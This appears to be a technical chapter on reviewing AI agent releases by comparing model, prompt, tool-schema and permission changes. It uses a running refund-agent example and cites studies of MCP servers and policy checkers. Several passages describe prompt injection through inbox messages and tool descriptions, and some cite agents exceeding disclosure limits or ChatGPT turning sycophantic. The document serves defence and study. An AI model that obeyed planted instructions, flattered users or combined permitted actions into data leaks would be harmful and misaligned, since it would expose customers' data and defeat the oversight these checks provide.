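To find that out, a team can run all four combinations of old and new model with old and new prompt. Let y be the measured result, with the model named first and the prompt second. Then

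interaction = (y(new, new) − y(new, old)) − (y(old, new) − y(old, old))

The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt on the new model, and the second is its effect on the old model. If the two are equal, the interaction is zero, and the effect of changing both the prompt and the model is the sum of their separate effects.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, gives an example in which they don't. Liu tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on questions that require combining several facts, with and without an instruction to review each step. Both had a tool. The scores run from 0 to 1:

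| Model | Tool only | Tool and review | Effect of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8 billion parameters) | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.072 |
| Larger (70 billion parameters) | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |

A team that had tested the larger model and the review instruction separately, each against the first cell, would have predicted a score of 0.369 + 0.212 − 0.284 = 0.297 for the two together. The actual score was 0.441, so the interaction is 0.144. The larger model had only one run of 100 questions, so the size of the interaction is uncertain. Over ten runs, the review instruction lowered the smaller model's average score by 0.040.

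Interactions of this size may be uncommon. Liu also tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on the smaller model, and a formula that added up their separate effects explained about 92% of the variation. In *Model or Scaffold?*, pairings of model and scaffold accounted for only 5% of the variation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found 0.5% for safety results, but it also found that a scaffold's effect depended heavily on which set of safety tests the researchers used. A team should therefore calculate the interaction separately for each kind of effect it cares about, since an average over many tasks can easily hide one rare but serious action.

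Testing every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, because each additional change doubles the number of combinations. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *ClawsBench*, tested office agents with and without two additions: files explaining how to use each service, and a prompt with general safety and working rules. They ran all four combinations for only five of their eleven pairings of model and scaffold. For five others they ran only "neither" and "both", because the strongest models were expensive. Those two runs measure the joint effect of the additions but can't isolate the effect of each.

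A method that takes less work is to start from the new version and undo one change at a time. Anthropic did this when it investigated a line in Claude Code's prompt that limited text between tool calls. Weeks of testing before release had shown no problem, but when Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic concluded that the line had done harm in combination with other prompt changes.

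Undoing changes one at a time works well for an effect that needs two changes together, because undoing either one removes the effect. It can fail if either change is enough by itself, because the other still produces the effect. In that case, adding each change separately to the old version will reveal both causes.

None of these methods can detect an effect that the tests don't measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause this. It had tested the combined model before launch, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

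### The refund agent's four changes

The refund agent's version 2 needs these comparisons:

| Change | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| New model snapshot | All behavioural tests, and a search for unexpected differences |
| "cc" argument for replies | The two tool definitions, the addresses the mail account can write to, and behavioural tests |
| Access to all of crm/ | The two sets of permissions, alone and together with "cc", and behavioural tests |
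| Refund check on each item | The two versions of the code, and behavioural tests on orders that the two rules treat differently |

Because the model has changed, tracing does not let the shop skip any behavioural tests. If the shop released the new refund check separately, it could compare the old and new code and test only the orders for which the two rules give different results. The shop also has to write new tests, because its existing ones never include a "cc" field or a file from crm/payments/.

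Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions of the agent. The shop can start with version 2 and four copies of it, each with one change undone. Suppose version 2 sometimes emails a payment record to an address that isn't on the ticket. It needs both the wider file access and the "cc" argument to do this, so the behavior will disappear in the two copies that lack one of them. Adding either change alone to version 1 would not produce it.

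The model and the "cc" argument are worth testing in all four combinations of old and new, because the tool definition is part of the model's input. Suppose the shop writes 200 test tickets in which a customer asks the agent to copy in a stranger. With the old definition, neither model can do it. With the new one, the old model might comply on 1 ticket and the new model on 12. The interaction is then 11 tickets in 200, or 5.5 percentage points. Keeping the old model would make copying in strangers rarer, but preventing it would require removing or restricting the "cc" argument.

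## Comparing tool definitions

The refund agent's new "cc" argument is an entry in a tool definition, so a program can find it by comparing the old and new definitions, without running the agent. Most software for comparing definitions checks whether an update will break existing calls. An update can pass that check and still give an agent new authority.

### Why compatibility is the wrong question

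Before installing an update, a programmer needs to know whether it is backward compatible, meaning that every call that worked before still works. A person who approved a tool for an agent needs to know instead whether new calls can do more than the old ones could.

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands and edit files on someone's computer. In version 0.1.34, its execute_command tool accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected calls that contained anything else. Version 0.1.35 added an optional shell argument, which accepts any text and names the program that interprets the command. The update is compatible because every old call still works. But as Ameur and colleagues point out, a command rule written for one shell no longer determines what may run. For example, a rule that blocks rm, the usual delete command on Macs and Linux, would let through Remove-Item.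 That command does nothing in bash, a common shell on those systems, but it deletes files in PowerShell.

Desktop Commander's release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, openly present the change as a convenience for people who switch between shells, alongside a section on better security. They also describe a new configuration tool that can change the default shell. A reviewer who rejected the new argument would have to restrict that tool as well, because it has the same effect.

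Some security software still ranks changes mainly by what they break. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) is a draft specification for a program that sits between agents and their tools. It rates removing an argument as critical and adding an optional one as a warning, so removing Desktop Commander's time limit argument would rank above adding one that lets the agent choose a shell. A separate check in the same draft raises a critical alert whenever the hash of a tool's description or argument list changes, so adding one optional argument would set off both a warning and a critical alert.

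MCP servers describe tool arguments in JSON Schema, a language for specifying which data a program accepts. Let S be the old schema, S′ the new one, and [S] the set of calls that S accepts. The update is compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that the new schema accepts every call the old one did. Ruling out new authority requires the reverse, [S′] ⊆ [S], at least for the arguments that matter. An update can fail both tests. For instance, a new required argument breaks every old call and may also give the agent a new choice.

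### How SchemaCaps compares two schemas

The SchemaCaps method (Ameur et al., November 2026) treats each tool argument as a coordinate, so a call is a point with one value per argument. It adds a coordinate for undeclared fields because "open" schemas accept arguments they don't list.

A call may leave out an argument, so the method compares effective values. An argument's effective value is the value given in the call or, if the call omits it, the default stated in the schema. If there is no default either, the effective value is ⊥, which stands for "the server decides". This matters when an update removes something. Suppose a tool requires the agent to name a folder, and a new version drops that argument. The argument list is shorter, but the server now picks the folder, which it could not do before.

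An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how something runs. Examples include a webhook address or a choice of shell, but not search filters, page numbers or the text of a message. The client (the program that connects the agent to the server) keeps its own list of arguments considered harmless and treats all others as carrying authority. It ignores the server's labels, so a vendor can't disguise a dangerous argument by giving it a harmless-sounding name.

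Let K be the coordinates that carry authority, including those for undeclared fields. Write π_K[S] for the set of combinations of effective values that those coordinates can take in calls S accepts. An update is "non-amplifying" if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

The condition concerns combinations of arguments because a schema can make one argument depend on another. Suppose a tool requires either an id or a full_path to identify a file, and an update makes both optional. The old schema already allowed a call to omit either one, but not both. Checking the arguments one at a time would miss that a call can now omit both, leaving the server to choose the file.

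When a schema has no such dependencies, checking each argument separately is enough. The full procedure decides whether to "re-bind" an approval, meaning to carry it over to the new schema without asking:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the client's list now marks as harmless an argument that the approval treated as carrying authority, suspend the tool.
3. If the server has withdrawn a "read-only" label or added a "destructive" one, suspend the tool. The same applies if it newly says that the tool deals with outside systems.
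4. If only the description or title has changed, keep the approval.
5. If the old schema makes arguments depend on one another, or refers to a definition the client can't find, suspend the tool.
6. Check every argument not marked harmless. Suspend the tool if the argument is new to a closed schema, has become optional, accepts an empty value for the first time or has a different default. Also suspend it if a compulsory argument has disappeared, if the schema now accepts undeclared fields, or if the program can't confirm that the new values lie within the old ones.
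7. Otherwise re-bind the approval and add a signed entry to a log.

Suspending a tool hides it from the model and blocks calls to it until a person decides. They can approve the new version, approve it with tighter limits or refuse it.

The client also has to ask when it can't reach an answer. No algorithm can decide inclusion for every pair of schemas, and if an inconclusive check counted as a pass, a vendor could avoid questions by writing a schema too complicated to check. This rule leads to some needless questions, and their number may grow. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, tool inputs may now use alternatives, conditions and references to other definitions. These features are useful to developers, but several of them make arguments depend on one another, and when that happens SchemaCaps stops checking and asks.

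Ameur and colleagues used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a series of silently approved schema changes can't add up to a widening of authority. If each schema's authority lies within that of the one before, the last schema's authority lies within that of the first. The proof assumes that each comparison is correct. It also covers only the authority visible in the schemas, unless the server's effects never go beyond what the arguments permit.

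### The "cc" argument

Suppose the refund agent's reply tool takes a ticket number and a message in version 1, and its schema rejects all other fields. The server looks up the customer's address from the ticket. Version 2 adds an optional "cc" argument, which accepts any email address.

| Coordinate | Effective values in version 1 | Effective values in version 2 | New values within old? |
|---|---|---|---|
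| Ticket number | Any ticket number | Any ticket number | Yes |
| Message | Any text | Any text | Yes |
| cc | ⊥ only | ⊥ or any address | No |
| Undeclared fields | None | None | Yes |

Every version 1 call still works, so a compatibility check passes, but SchemaCaps suspends the reply tool at step 6. The shop could then approve version 2 on the condition that "cc" contains only addresses at its own domain, and the client would check this on every call.

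The vendor couldn't avoid the question by splitting the change across two releases. If the first release allowed undeclared fields and the second declared "cc", the client would ask at the first release.

The comparison would miss the widening if version 1's schema was already open to undeclared fields. That schema would accept a "cc" field with any value, even though the server ignored it, so declaring the field adds no new values and the client keeps the approval. The shop can guard against this by rejecting undeclared fields from the day it approves the tool and comparing later versions with that stricter schema.

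Ameur and colleagues tested a similar case. An agent could send reports to a team address, an update widened the allowed destinations, and a hidden instruction in the inbox told the agent to forward reports to an outsider. The theft succeeded under a compatibility rule, but SchemaCaps blocked it. The "agent" was a script that always obeyed the instruction, so the test shows what the client would permit but doesn't measure how often a real model would obey it.

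### Evidence from real releases

To see whether vendors ship such changes, the researchers collected the tool lists of 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They compared each release with the next sampled one from the same server and found 1,197 cases where a tool's input schema had changed, 580 of which were compatible changes.

Among the compatible changes, 412 (71%) widened at least one argument or allowed undeclared fields. That count covers all arguments, whether or not they carry authority, so it includes changes as minor as a higher limit on search results. At least 76 of the compatible changes (13%) added or widened an argument that does carry authority, which is the more useful figure.

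The count of 76 changes relied on human judgement. A program that looks for telling names first flagged 84 changes. Two researchers then separately labelled a sample of arguments, and a third settled their 29 disagreements. This review confirmed 66 of the flagged changes and added 10 that the program had missed. It overlooked an argument called saveScript, for example. About a quarter of the arguments the program flagged were false alarms, so names are a poor guide to authority, and SchemaCaps doesn't rely on them by default.

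The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers, and two servers accounted for 62 of them. One, which automates mobile phones, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools. The other, which tracks software errors, let the agent name a regional web address in 15 tools. None of the flagged changes came from MCP's official reference servers. The study is good evidence that ordinary updates widen tools in this way, but the share could be very different in another collection of servers, since one vendor's decision can add dozens of cases at once.

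The comparison itself also made errors at first. Ameur and colleagues built it on an existing program for comparing schemas, which they tested on 600 artificial pairs whose right answers they could find by listing every possible value. In 314 pairs, the new schema allowed values that the old one didn't, but the program missed this in 37 of them. Correcting how it handled true-or-false arguments reduced the errors to 9, and a random search for counterexamples caught the rest. All six of the widened pairs with "if–then" conditions needed that search, which can miss counterexamples.

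The version of SchemaCaps that the paper's reviewers saw silently accepted 27 of 330 artificial changes that added authority. In 24 of the 27, the update had removed an argument that was compulsory or had a default, as with the folder above. The researchers had audited their results on real servers using a check with the same flaw, so the audit couldn't have revealed the mistake. After they fixed the rule, SchemaCaps missed none of the 330 changes and none of another 333. However, the same generator produced both sets, and the researchers left out schemas with too many possible values to list, so errors are most likely to remain in large, complicated schemas.

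### What clients do when a tool widens

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products and tested four of them against a server that changed a file-reading tool mid-session. The server removed a limit on which files the tool could read and added an argument for a web address, but kept the tool's name and description the same. MCP's own TypeScript and Python toolkits sent a call that only the new schema allowed. The Vercel AI SDK, another developer toolkit, also silently adopted the new schema by default. The fourth, a security scanner called mcp-scan, gave no warning because it compared only descriptions.

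The researchers found from VS Code's source code that the editor stores approvals under an identifier derived from the tool's name, so an approval still applies after any change of arguments. Claude Code also matches its permission rules to tool names, according to its documentation. The researchers could not determine how Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor handle approvals.

Vercel's toolkit has an optional check that compares hashes of each tool's description, input schema and title. According to a code comment reproduced by Socket, each application is responsible for storing the baseline and deciding how to respond to changes. The check detects changes in these fields, but not whether the tool can now do more.

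ChatGPT's frozen snapshots would keep the "cc" argument unavailable until an administrator reviewed it. OpenAI says that calls may keep working after a vendor adds an optional argument, but that an incompatible change can cause errors. Users complain about a broken tool, but a new optional argument may go unnoticed.

### Pinning, signing and scanning

The simplest alternative to SchemaCaps is to pin the whole definition and request approval for every change. This catches every change to the definition and needs no theory of authority. But it also requires approval when a vendor fixes a spelling mistake or restricts a tool, and in the pilot it would have produced roughly three times as many approval requests as SchemaCaps. Pinning is safer when a server changes its behaviour and rewrites a description in the same release, because the new description gives someone a chance to notice, while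 SchemaCaps keeps the existing approval.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that the vendor digitally sign each tool definition with a private key and the client check the signature with the matching public key. Any change to the definition requires a new signed version, and the client asks the user to approve every new version. If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, the client reports tampering. The signed definition also lists the permissions the tool needs.

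Signatures let a client distinguish a genuine tool from a copy with the same name and description, which SchemaCaps doesn't do. A client that expected Postmark's signature would have rejected the fake Postmark package. But a valid signature shows only who published a version, so a vendor can still sign one that widens what a tool can do. Vendors and clients would also need a trusted way to exchange keys, and Kraishan found that MCP's official registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions.

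Bhatt and colleagues also suggest signing a hash of the "API contract", a formal description of the service behind the tool. In one of their examples, a wallpaper tool keeps its version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial information and uploading it. They argue that hashing the contract would expose changes on the server. The hash would reveal a change to the service's declared interface, but the tool could steal documents without changing that interface.

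Scanning the server's source code can show more than its definitions do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that searches code and tool descriptions for signs of abilities such as running commands, writing files or contacting the network. The scanner can also run the server in an isolated environment, send it hostile inputs and record what the server does to the operating system. A reviewer could scan two versions and compare the lists of abilities.

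The researchers tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code search flagged both servers written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it can't yet read. Running the servers flagged all nine, but this is limited evidence that the method detects flaws, because the test included no safe servers and five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having different flaws. The method may partly be detecting things that any JavaScript server does.

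Lists of abilities are also too coarse to detect many widenings. An email server contacts the network both before and after it starts copying messages to a thief, so its list wouldn't change. The list for the refund agent's reply tool wouldn't change either, since both versions send email.

Other scanners follow data more closely. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes one that looks for arguments that reach a dangerous operation without their values being checked. Its developers inspected 41 of the 377 servers it flagged and confirmed 37 of them, or 90%. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes another that uses fake credentials as bait to test whether a server can read files outside a stated policy. The paper distinguishes this test from checking whether a tool's code matches its description. A description may accurately state that a tool copies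 local files without specifying which folders it may copy from, so a reviewer still needs a policy to compare the tool with.

### Changes that a definition doesn't show

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compared two releases of MCP's reference Git server, which manages versions of code. The relevant tool definition was the same in both, but the same call had a different security effect in each.

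The paper also shows that going back to an old version can be dangerous. If an agent asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository (a project folder) and gives only a name, version 1.4.0 makes the repository private, while version 1.3.0 makes it public. If an operator rolls back the safer version, or a request reaches a machine that still runs the old one, a call meant to create a private repository creates a public one. The operator should compare definitions before a rollback too, and should have the agent state important choices explicitly, since both versions applied the private option when the researchers set it in the call.

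The fake Postmark package also did its harm without changing the tool's definition, because the thief put the extra recipient in the server's code. An honest vendor who wanted to offer copies of emails would add a "cc" argument, which SchemaCaps would flag. Repeating stored test calls, as Chen and colleagues do, catches some hidden changes, but probably not this one.

Descriptions cause a different problem because the model reads them when it chooses a tool. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that MCP does not restrict this text and that individual arguments can have descriptions too. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* quotes a real description containing an instruction to call a second tool, mark_email_as_handled, after the model finishes its task.

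Small edits to a tool's description can greatly change how often a model uses it. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), researchers let models choose between tools with original and edited descriptions. The edits added phrases such as "Trusted by OpenAI" and an instruction to call the tool whenever possible. With the edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. Newer models may be harder to sway, but an operator can't assume so without testing them.

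SchemaCaps excludes descriptions from its comparison because new wording doesn't change which calls the server accepts. Suppose the shop approves "cc" for any address, and a later release adds a sentence to the tool's description telling the agent to copy an outside "quality team" on every refund. No argument has changed, so the client doesn't ask for new approval, and customers' messages start going to strangers. The agent already had the authority to send those copies because the shop had approved "cc" for any address. If the shop had limited "cc" to its own domain, the client would block those copies regardless of the description.

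## Comparing permissions, alone and in combination

A tool definition limits what an agent can ask for, but permissions determine which of its requests succeed. When the refund agent's access changes from crm/tickets/ to all of crm/, a reviewer can see from the text that it has grown. Larger policies are much harder to read because they contain many rules, some of which override others. A program can compare two versions of such a policy exactly by translating both into logic.

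Even an exact comparison of permissions can miss new authority, because an agent can use several permissions together. The reviewer also has to check what the new set allows as a whole.

### Turning a policy into a formula

A permission policy is a list of rules that allow or deny requests. Each request has a person or program making it, an action, and a file or other resource to act on. In the policy language of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, a request succeeds if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. For a request x, that gives

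P(x) = (A₁(x) ∨ A₂(x) ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁(x) ∨ D₂(x) ∨ …)

The A terms are the allow rules and the D terms are the deny rules. The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not", respectively. P(x) is true exactly when the policy grants the request.

Let P₁ be the old policy and P₂ the new one. The new policy allows something the old one did not if at least one request satisfies

P₂(x) ∧ ¬P₁(x)

A solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here, those values describe a request that the new policy allows and the old one denies. The solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists. It works from the rules themselves, because a file name can be almost any text and there are too many possible requests to try each one. For example, it can use the fact that every name beginning with "crm/tickets/" also begins with "crm/". Swapping the two policies in the formula finds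 access that the new policy takes away.

### From Margrave to Zelkova

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that lists every kind of request whose answer differs between two policies. Margrave turns each policy into a decision diagram, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions such as "Is this person a student?" Each route through the chart ends in an answer such as "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". To compare two policies, Margrave follows both charts at once and records the pair of answers at the end of each route.

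The main example in the Margrave paper is a university's grading policy. Faculty can view and assign both internal and external grades, and the university wants only faculty to assign external ones. Someone then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave compares the two policies and reports eight combinations that have changed from "not applicable" to "permit". They cover two actions (viewing and assigning) and two kinds of grade, for assistants who are also registered as students and for those who aren't. Four of the eight involve external grades, which should alert the administrator, because hiring assistants was not supposed to affect external grades.

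Margrave did not require anyone to specify in advance that assistants must not assign external grades. This makes the method useful for reviewing releases, since a team rarely has a complete written list of what should never happen. A reviewer can also test a statement about the change itself, such as "no request involving external grades has a different answer".

Fisler and colleagues also tried Margrave on a policy with 50 yes-or-no variables, from a working program for managing academic conferences. Translating the policy took about two seconds, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds. But Margrave supported only part of XACML, the standard policy language it read, and left out complex conditions. A later manual, Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, shows a query for requests on which two policies disagree. The query returns a single case, in which someone who is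 both an author and a reviewer asks to read a paper they are assigned to review despite a conflict of interest.

AWS built a tool called Zelkova to compare access policies that contain wildcards, network addresses and many kinds of condition. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes the tool. Zelkova uses SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which can reason about text and numbers as well as true-or-false values.

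In one example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets anyone read anything in the folder cs240/, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova can prove that Y allows everything X does. X doesn't allow everything Y does, because Y also lets students open a class roster and lets people outside the university open the exam answers.

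Two other policies both seem to let a message queue accept messages only from a source called mytopic. But one adds the prefix ForAllValues to its condition, so the condition applies only if the request names a source. Anyone can therefore send messages to that queue by leaving the source out.

This kind of comparison is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and AWS's services were already calling it millions of times a day in 2018. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first result. If they all run out of time, or the policy contains something Zelkova can't translate, it returns "unknown".

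Zelkova gave less detail than Margrave. It reported whether one policy was less permissive than the other, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable, but it didn't give an example of a request that the two policies treated differently. Backes and colleagues listed adding such examples as future work.

### What CheckNoNewAccess returns, and what it can't see

AWS began selling this comparison in November 2023. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass and look more closely at the rest.

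According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the customer submits the existing policy, the new policy and their type. The service returns PASS or FAIL, a short message, and reasons that identify a rule by its label and its position in the policy. PASS means that the new policy allows no new access. FAIL means only that it might, because the service also returns FAIL when it can't reach a definite answer, which AWS's *Checks for validating policies* says is rare. The service names one offending rule at a time, so a customer with several has to rerun the check after fixing each one. The response has no field for an example request.

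The check is cheap enough for a team to run on every proposed change. AWS charges about £1.97 for 1,000 checks in its European Sovereign Cloud, and *Amazon IAM Access Analyzer pricing* lists ¥0.01306 per check in China.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a new policy that fails the check even though it is shorter than the old one. The old policy let people start and stop only virtual machines labelled with their own user name, and the new one drops that condition. The guide also shows how to compare every new version with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version.

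The service compares only the two policies it receives. It can't look up whether an account belongs to a particular organisation, so it can't properly compare rules that depend on membership. If a second policy gives the same agent more access, the customer has to check that one too. The service also has no information about what the files contain. If the shop starts saving payment records under crm/tickets/, the refund agent can read them, and the check will still pass because the agent's policy hasn't changed.

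### The refund agent's file access

The two versions of the refund agent's file policy translate into these formulas:

P₁: action = read ∧ path begins with "crm/tickets/"

P₂: action = read ∧ path begins with "crm/"

To find new access, the solver searches for a request that satisfies

action = read ∧ path begins with "crm/" ∧ ¬(path begins with "crm/tickets/")

One solution is a request by the agent to read crm/payments/2026-11.csv. A reviewer can understand that without knowing any logic. But the solver has no list of existing files and can return any request that fits, so its first answer might be a meaningless name such as crm/a. The reviewer can ask about payment records by adding the condition that the path begins with "crm/payments/".

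The opposite search, for something version 1 could read and version 2 can't, has no solution. Version 2 is therefore strictly more permissive, even though the edit only deleted the eight characters "tickets/".

Now suppose that the shop had instead kept version 1's rule and added three more:

- Allow reading everything under crm/tickets/ (the existing rule).
- Allow reading everything under crm/tickets/open/.
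- Allow reading everything under crm/tickets/closed/.
- Deny reading everything under crm/payments/.

The policy is four times as long, but the agent can read the same files as before. The two new allow rules cover files that the first rule already covered, and the deny rule blocks files that no rule allowed. A solver would find no request that one policy allows and the other denies. The deny rule is still worth having, because it would keep the agent out of the payment records if a later release allowed access to the rest of crm/.

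These answers are reliable only if the formula matches how the real system enforces the policy. On many computers, for instance, ".." in a path means "go up one folder", so crm/tickets/../payments/2026-11.csv leads to a payment record. That path begins with "crm/tickets/", so a formula that treats it as plain text would count it as allowed in version 1. The shop has to make sure its file system resolves such paths before it applies the policy.

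A yes-or-no answer may also not be enough. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) argue that it would help to know how a policy's permissiveness has changed as well. One could count the newly allowed requests, but a count treats a request for a payment record the same as one for a staff lunch menu, so it can't replace a judgement about what the new access exposes.

### Policies written for agents

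Companies can now apply this kind of policy to an agent's tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that checks each call against rules kept outside the agent's code. The rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS designed so programs could analyse it. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a sample rule that lets a refund agent call process_refund for amounts under 200. If the shop moved its own refund limit from the scaffold into a rule like that, a solver could compare the old and new limits.

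AWS released free tools for comparing sets of Cedar policies in June 2025. According to the Cedar documentation (2025), the tools provide "concrete counterexamples", meaning actual requests that break the property being tested. This addresses the main weakness of CheckNoNewAccess for a reviewer. Cedar's command-line program can test whether two sets of policies are equivalent, overlap, or one implies the other. To look for a widening, the reviewer would test whether version 2 implies version 1, meaning that version 1 already allowed everything version 2 allows.

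Teams can also write AgentCore rules in ordinary English, which AWS converts to Cedar. A reviewer should compare the resulting Cedar, not the English, because a small rewording could produce a different rule. The gateway blocks every call that no rule allows, but AWS notes that it covers only traffic that passes through it. If a new release lets the agent call a tool directly, the agent gains access that the policies don't control, even if the policies haven't changed.

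### Following chains of permitted steps

Sometimes a program can use one permission to obtain another. AWS's guide to its policy checks describes a developer who can create roles, which are sets of permissions that a program can take on. The developer could create a role that lets one service pass a more powerful role to another service. A program the developer controls may then gain permissions that nobody gave the developer. *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, a paper on AWS security, notes that preventing this kind of escalation often requires analyzing how resources in different services relate.

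In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether a given right will ever appear somewhere it wasn't before. In their general model, a table records each user's or program's rights over each resource, and commands can check the table, add or remove rights, and create new rows and columns. These commands are flexible enough to make the table work like a computer's memory, so the question becomes whether an arbitrary program will ever reach a certain step. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that for all programs.

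The problem becomes much easier if the rules for passing on rights are fixed and simple. Simple rules can still be hard to reason about informally. As Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned, they can interact in very complex ways that an attacker may exploit. The take-grant model, which Lipton and Snyder analysed in a well-known 1977 paper, makes those interactions precise. It represents a system as a graph, with a dot for each program or file and labelled arrows for the rights between them. Four rules can change the graph:

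- **Take:** if A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right that B has.
- **Grant:** if A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has.
- **Create:** A can create a new dot and hold rights over it.
- **Remove:** A can give up a right that it has.

If every dot is a program that can act, program A can obtain the right to read file F if and only if some program B already has that right and a chain of take or grant arrows connects A and B, whichever way each arrow points. For example, if B can take from A but A can't take from B, A can create a shared folder. B can then take access to the folder from A and put the right to read F in it, and A can take that right from the folder.

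A computer can check for such a chain in linear time by following the arrows, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. Because files can't act, including them adds conditions on the direction of the arrows, but the check still takes linear time.

The basic model is this fast because it leaves out detail. It can't express a rule such as "pay refunds only up to €50", and it assumes that every program will help pass rights along, even if the program's code would never do so. Its answer is therefore an upper limit on what could happen.

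### Counting the refund agent's combined reach

The refund agent can carry information from one place to another, though it doesn't gain rights by taking them from other programs. Researchers have used take-grant graphs to study how information moves, as well as rights. The shop can draw a similar graph, with an arrow to the agent from each folder it can read and an arrow from the agent to each address it can write to. Any route from a folder to an address is then a way for data to leave.

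Assume that crm/ contains only tickets and payment records, and group all addresses other than the customer's into one destination. The number of source-to-destination pairs is the number of sources multiplied by the number of destinations:

| Version | Sources it can read | Destinations it can write to | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Tickets | The customer on the ticket | 1 |
| Version 1 with wider file access | Tickets, payment records | The customer on the ticket | 2 |
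| Version 1 with "cc" | Tickets | The customer on the ticket, any outside address | 2 |
| Version 2 (both changes) | Tickets, payment records | The customer on the ticket, any outside address | 4 |

Either change alone widens what the agent can do. With the wider file access, it could send one customer another customer's payment records, and with the "cc" argument, it could send a ticket to a stranger. Only the two changes together let it send payment records to a stranger. The earlier interaction formula gives (4 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 1, and that extra pair is the most dangerous of the four.

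Two reviewers could easily miss the combined effect if one approved the file access and the other approved the tool. The first might reason that the agent writes only to customers, and the second that it reads only tickets, but both of these were true only in version 1.

The same change matters more for an agent that already has a lot of access. If an agent can read 40 folders, one new destination adds 40 pairs of folder and destination. So the reviewer needs the agent's full list of permissions, including the ones that haven't changed.

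With more programs, the routes get longer. Suppose the shop also has a reporting agent, which reads the folder notes/ and posts a weekly summary on a supplier's website. If a release allows the refund agent to write to notes/, payment records can reach the supplier in two steps. The supplier doesn't appear in the refund agent's permissions, and the reporting agent hasn't changed. A program can find such routes by starting at each source, following every arrow, and listing the destinations it reaches. It does this for both versions and reports the source-destination pairs that appear only in the new one.

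The result depends on how the reviewer draws the arrows. The refund agent's mail account could probably always send to any address, and only the reply tool restricted it to the customer. A graph based on the account's permissions would already show two pairs in version 1, so adding the "cc" argument would not appear to change anything. To detect the change, the shop has to include the tool's limits in the graph.

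### Agents whose permitted calls add up to too much

Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and lists harm from combinations of authorised actions as one way agents differ from models that only answer questions. Wei (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, proposes defining an agent's authority as a set of effects for a particular task instead of a list of tool permissions. The shop could then authorise the agent to tell a customer about their refund, and sending payment records to a stranger would exceed that authority even if every tool call were permitted.

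In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a guard checks each tool call separately. They gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on how much information it could disclose in total. An agent based on the model Qwen3-30B exceeded that limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every individual action was permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, the agent still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A third setup, which kept a running total and blocked any action that would exceed the limit, prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

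Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard. Both models had the same permissions, so the difference came from their behaviour. Pandey and colleagues warn that if a system is safe only because its current model behaves well, it may not stay safe when that model is replaced.

A running total can't catch every violation. In another of their examples, an assistant that schedules meetings is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Suppose it offers 10 o'clock when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when that appointment is a confidential interview. The user is free at both times in both cases, so either offer looks fine. But someone who knows the pattern could work out from an 11 o'clock offer that the user has an interview.

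Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard that looks at one run at a time can't catch this without sometimes raising false alarms. The rule forbids a difference between two runs, so any single run complies with it. A guard that never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag any run, even with a better model inside it.

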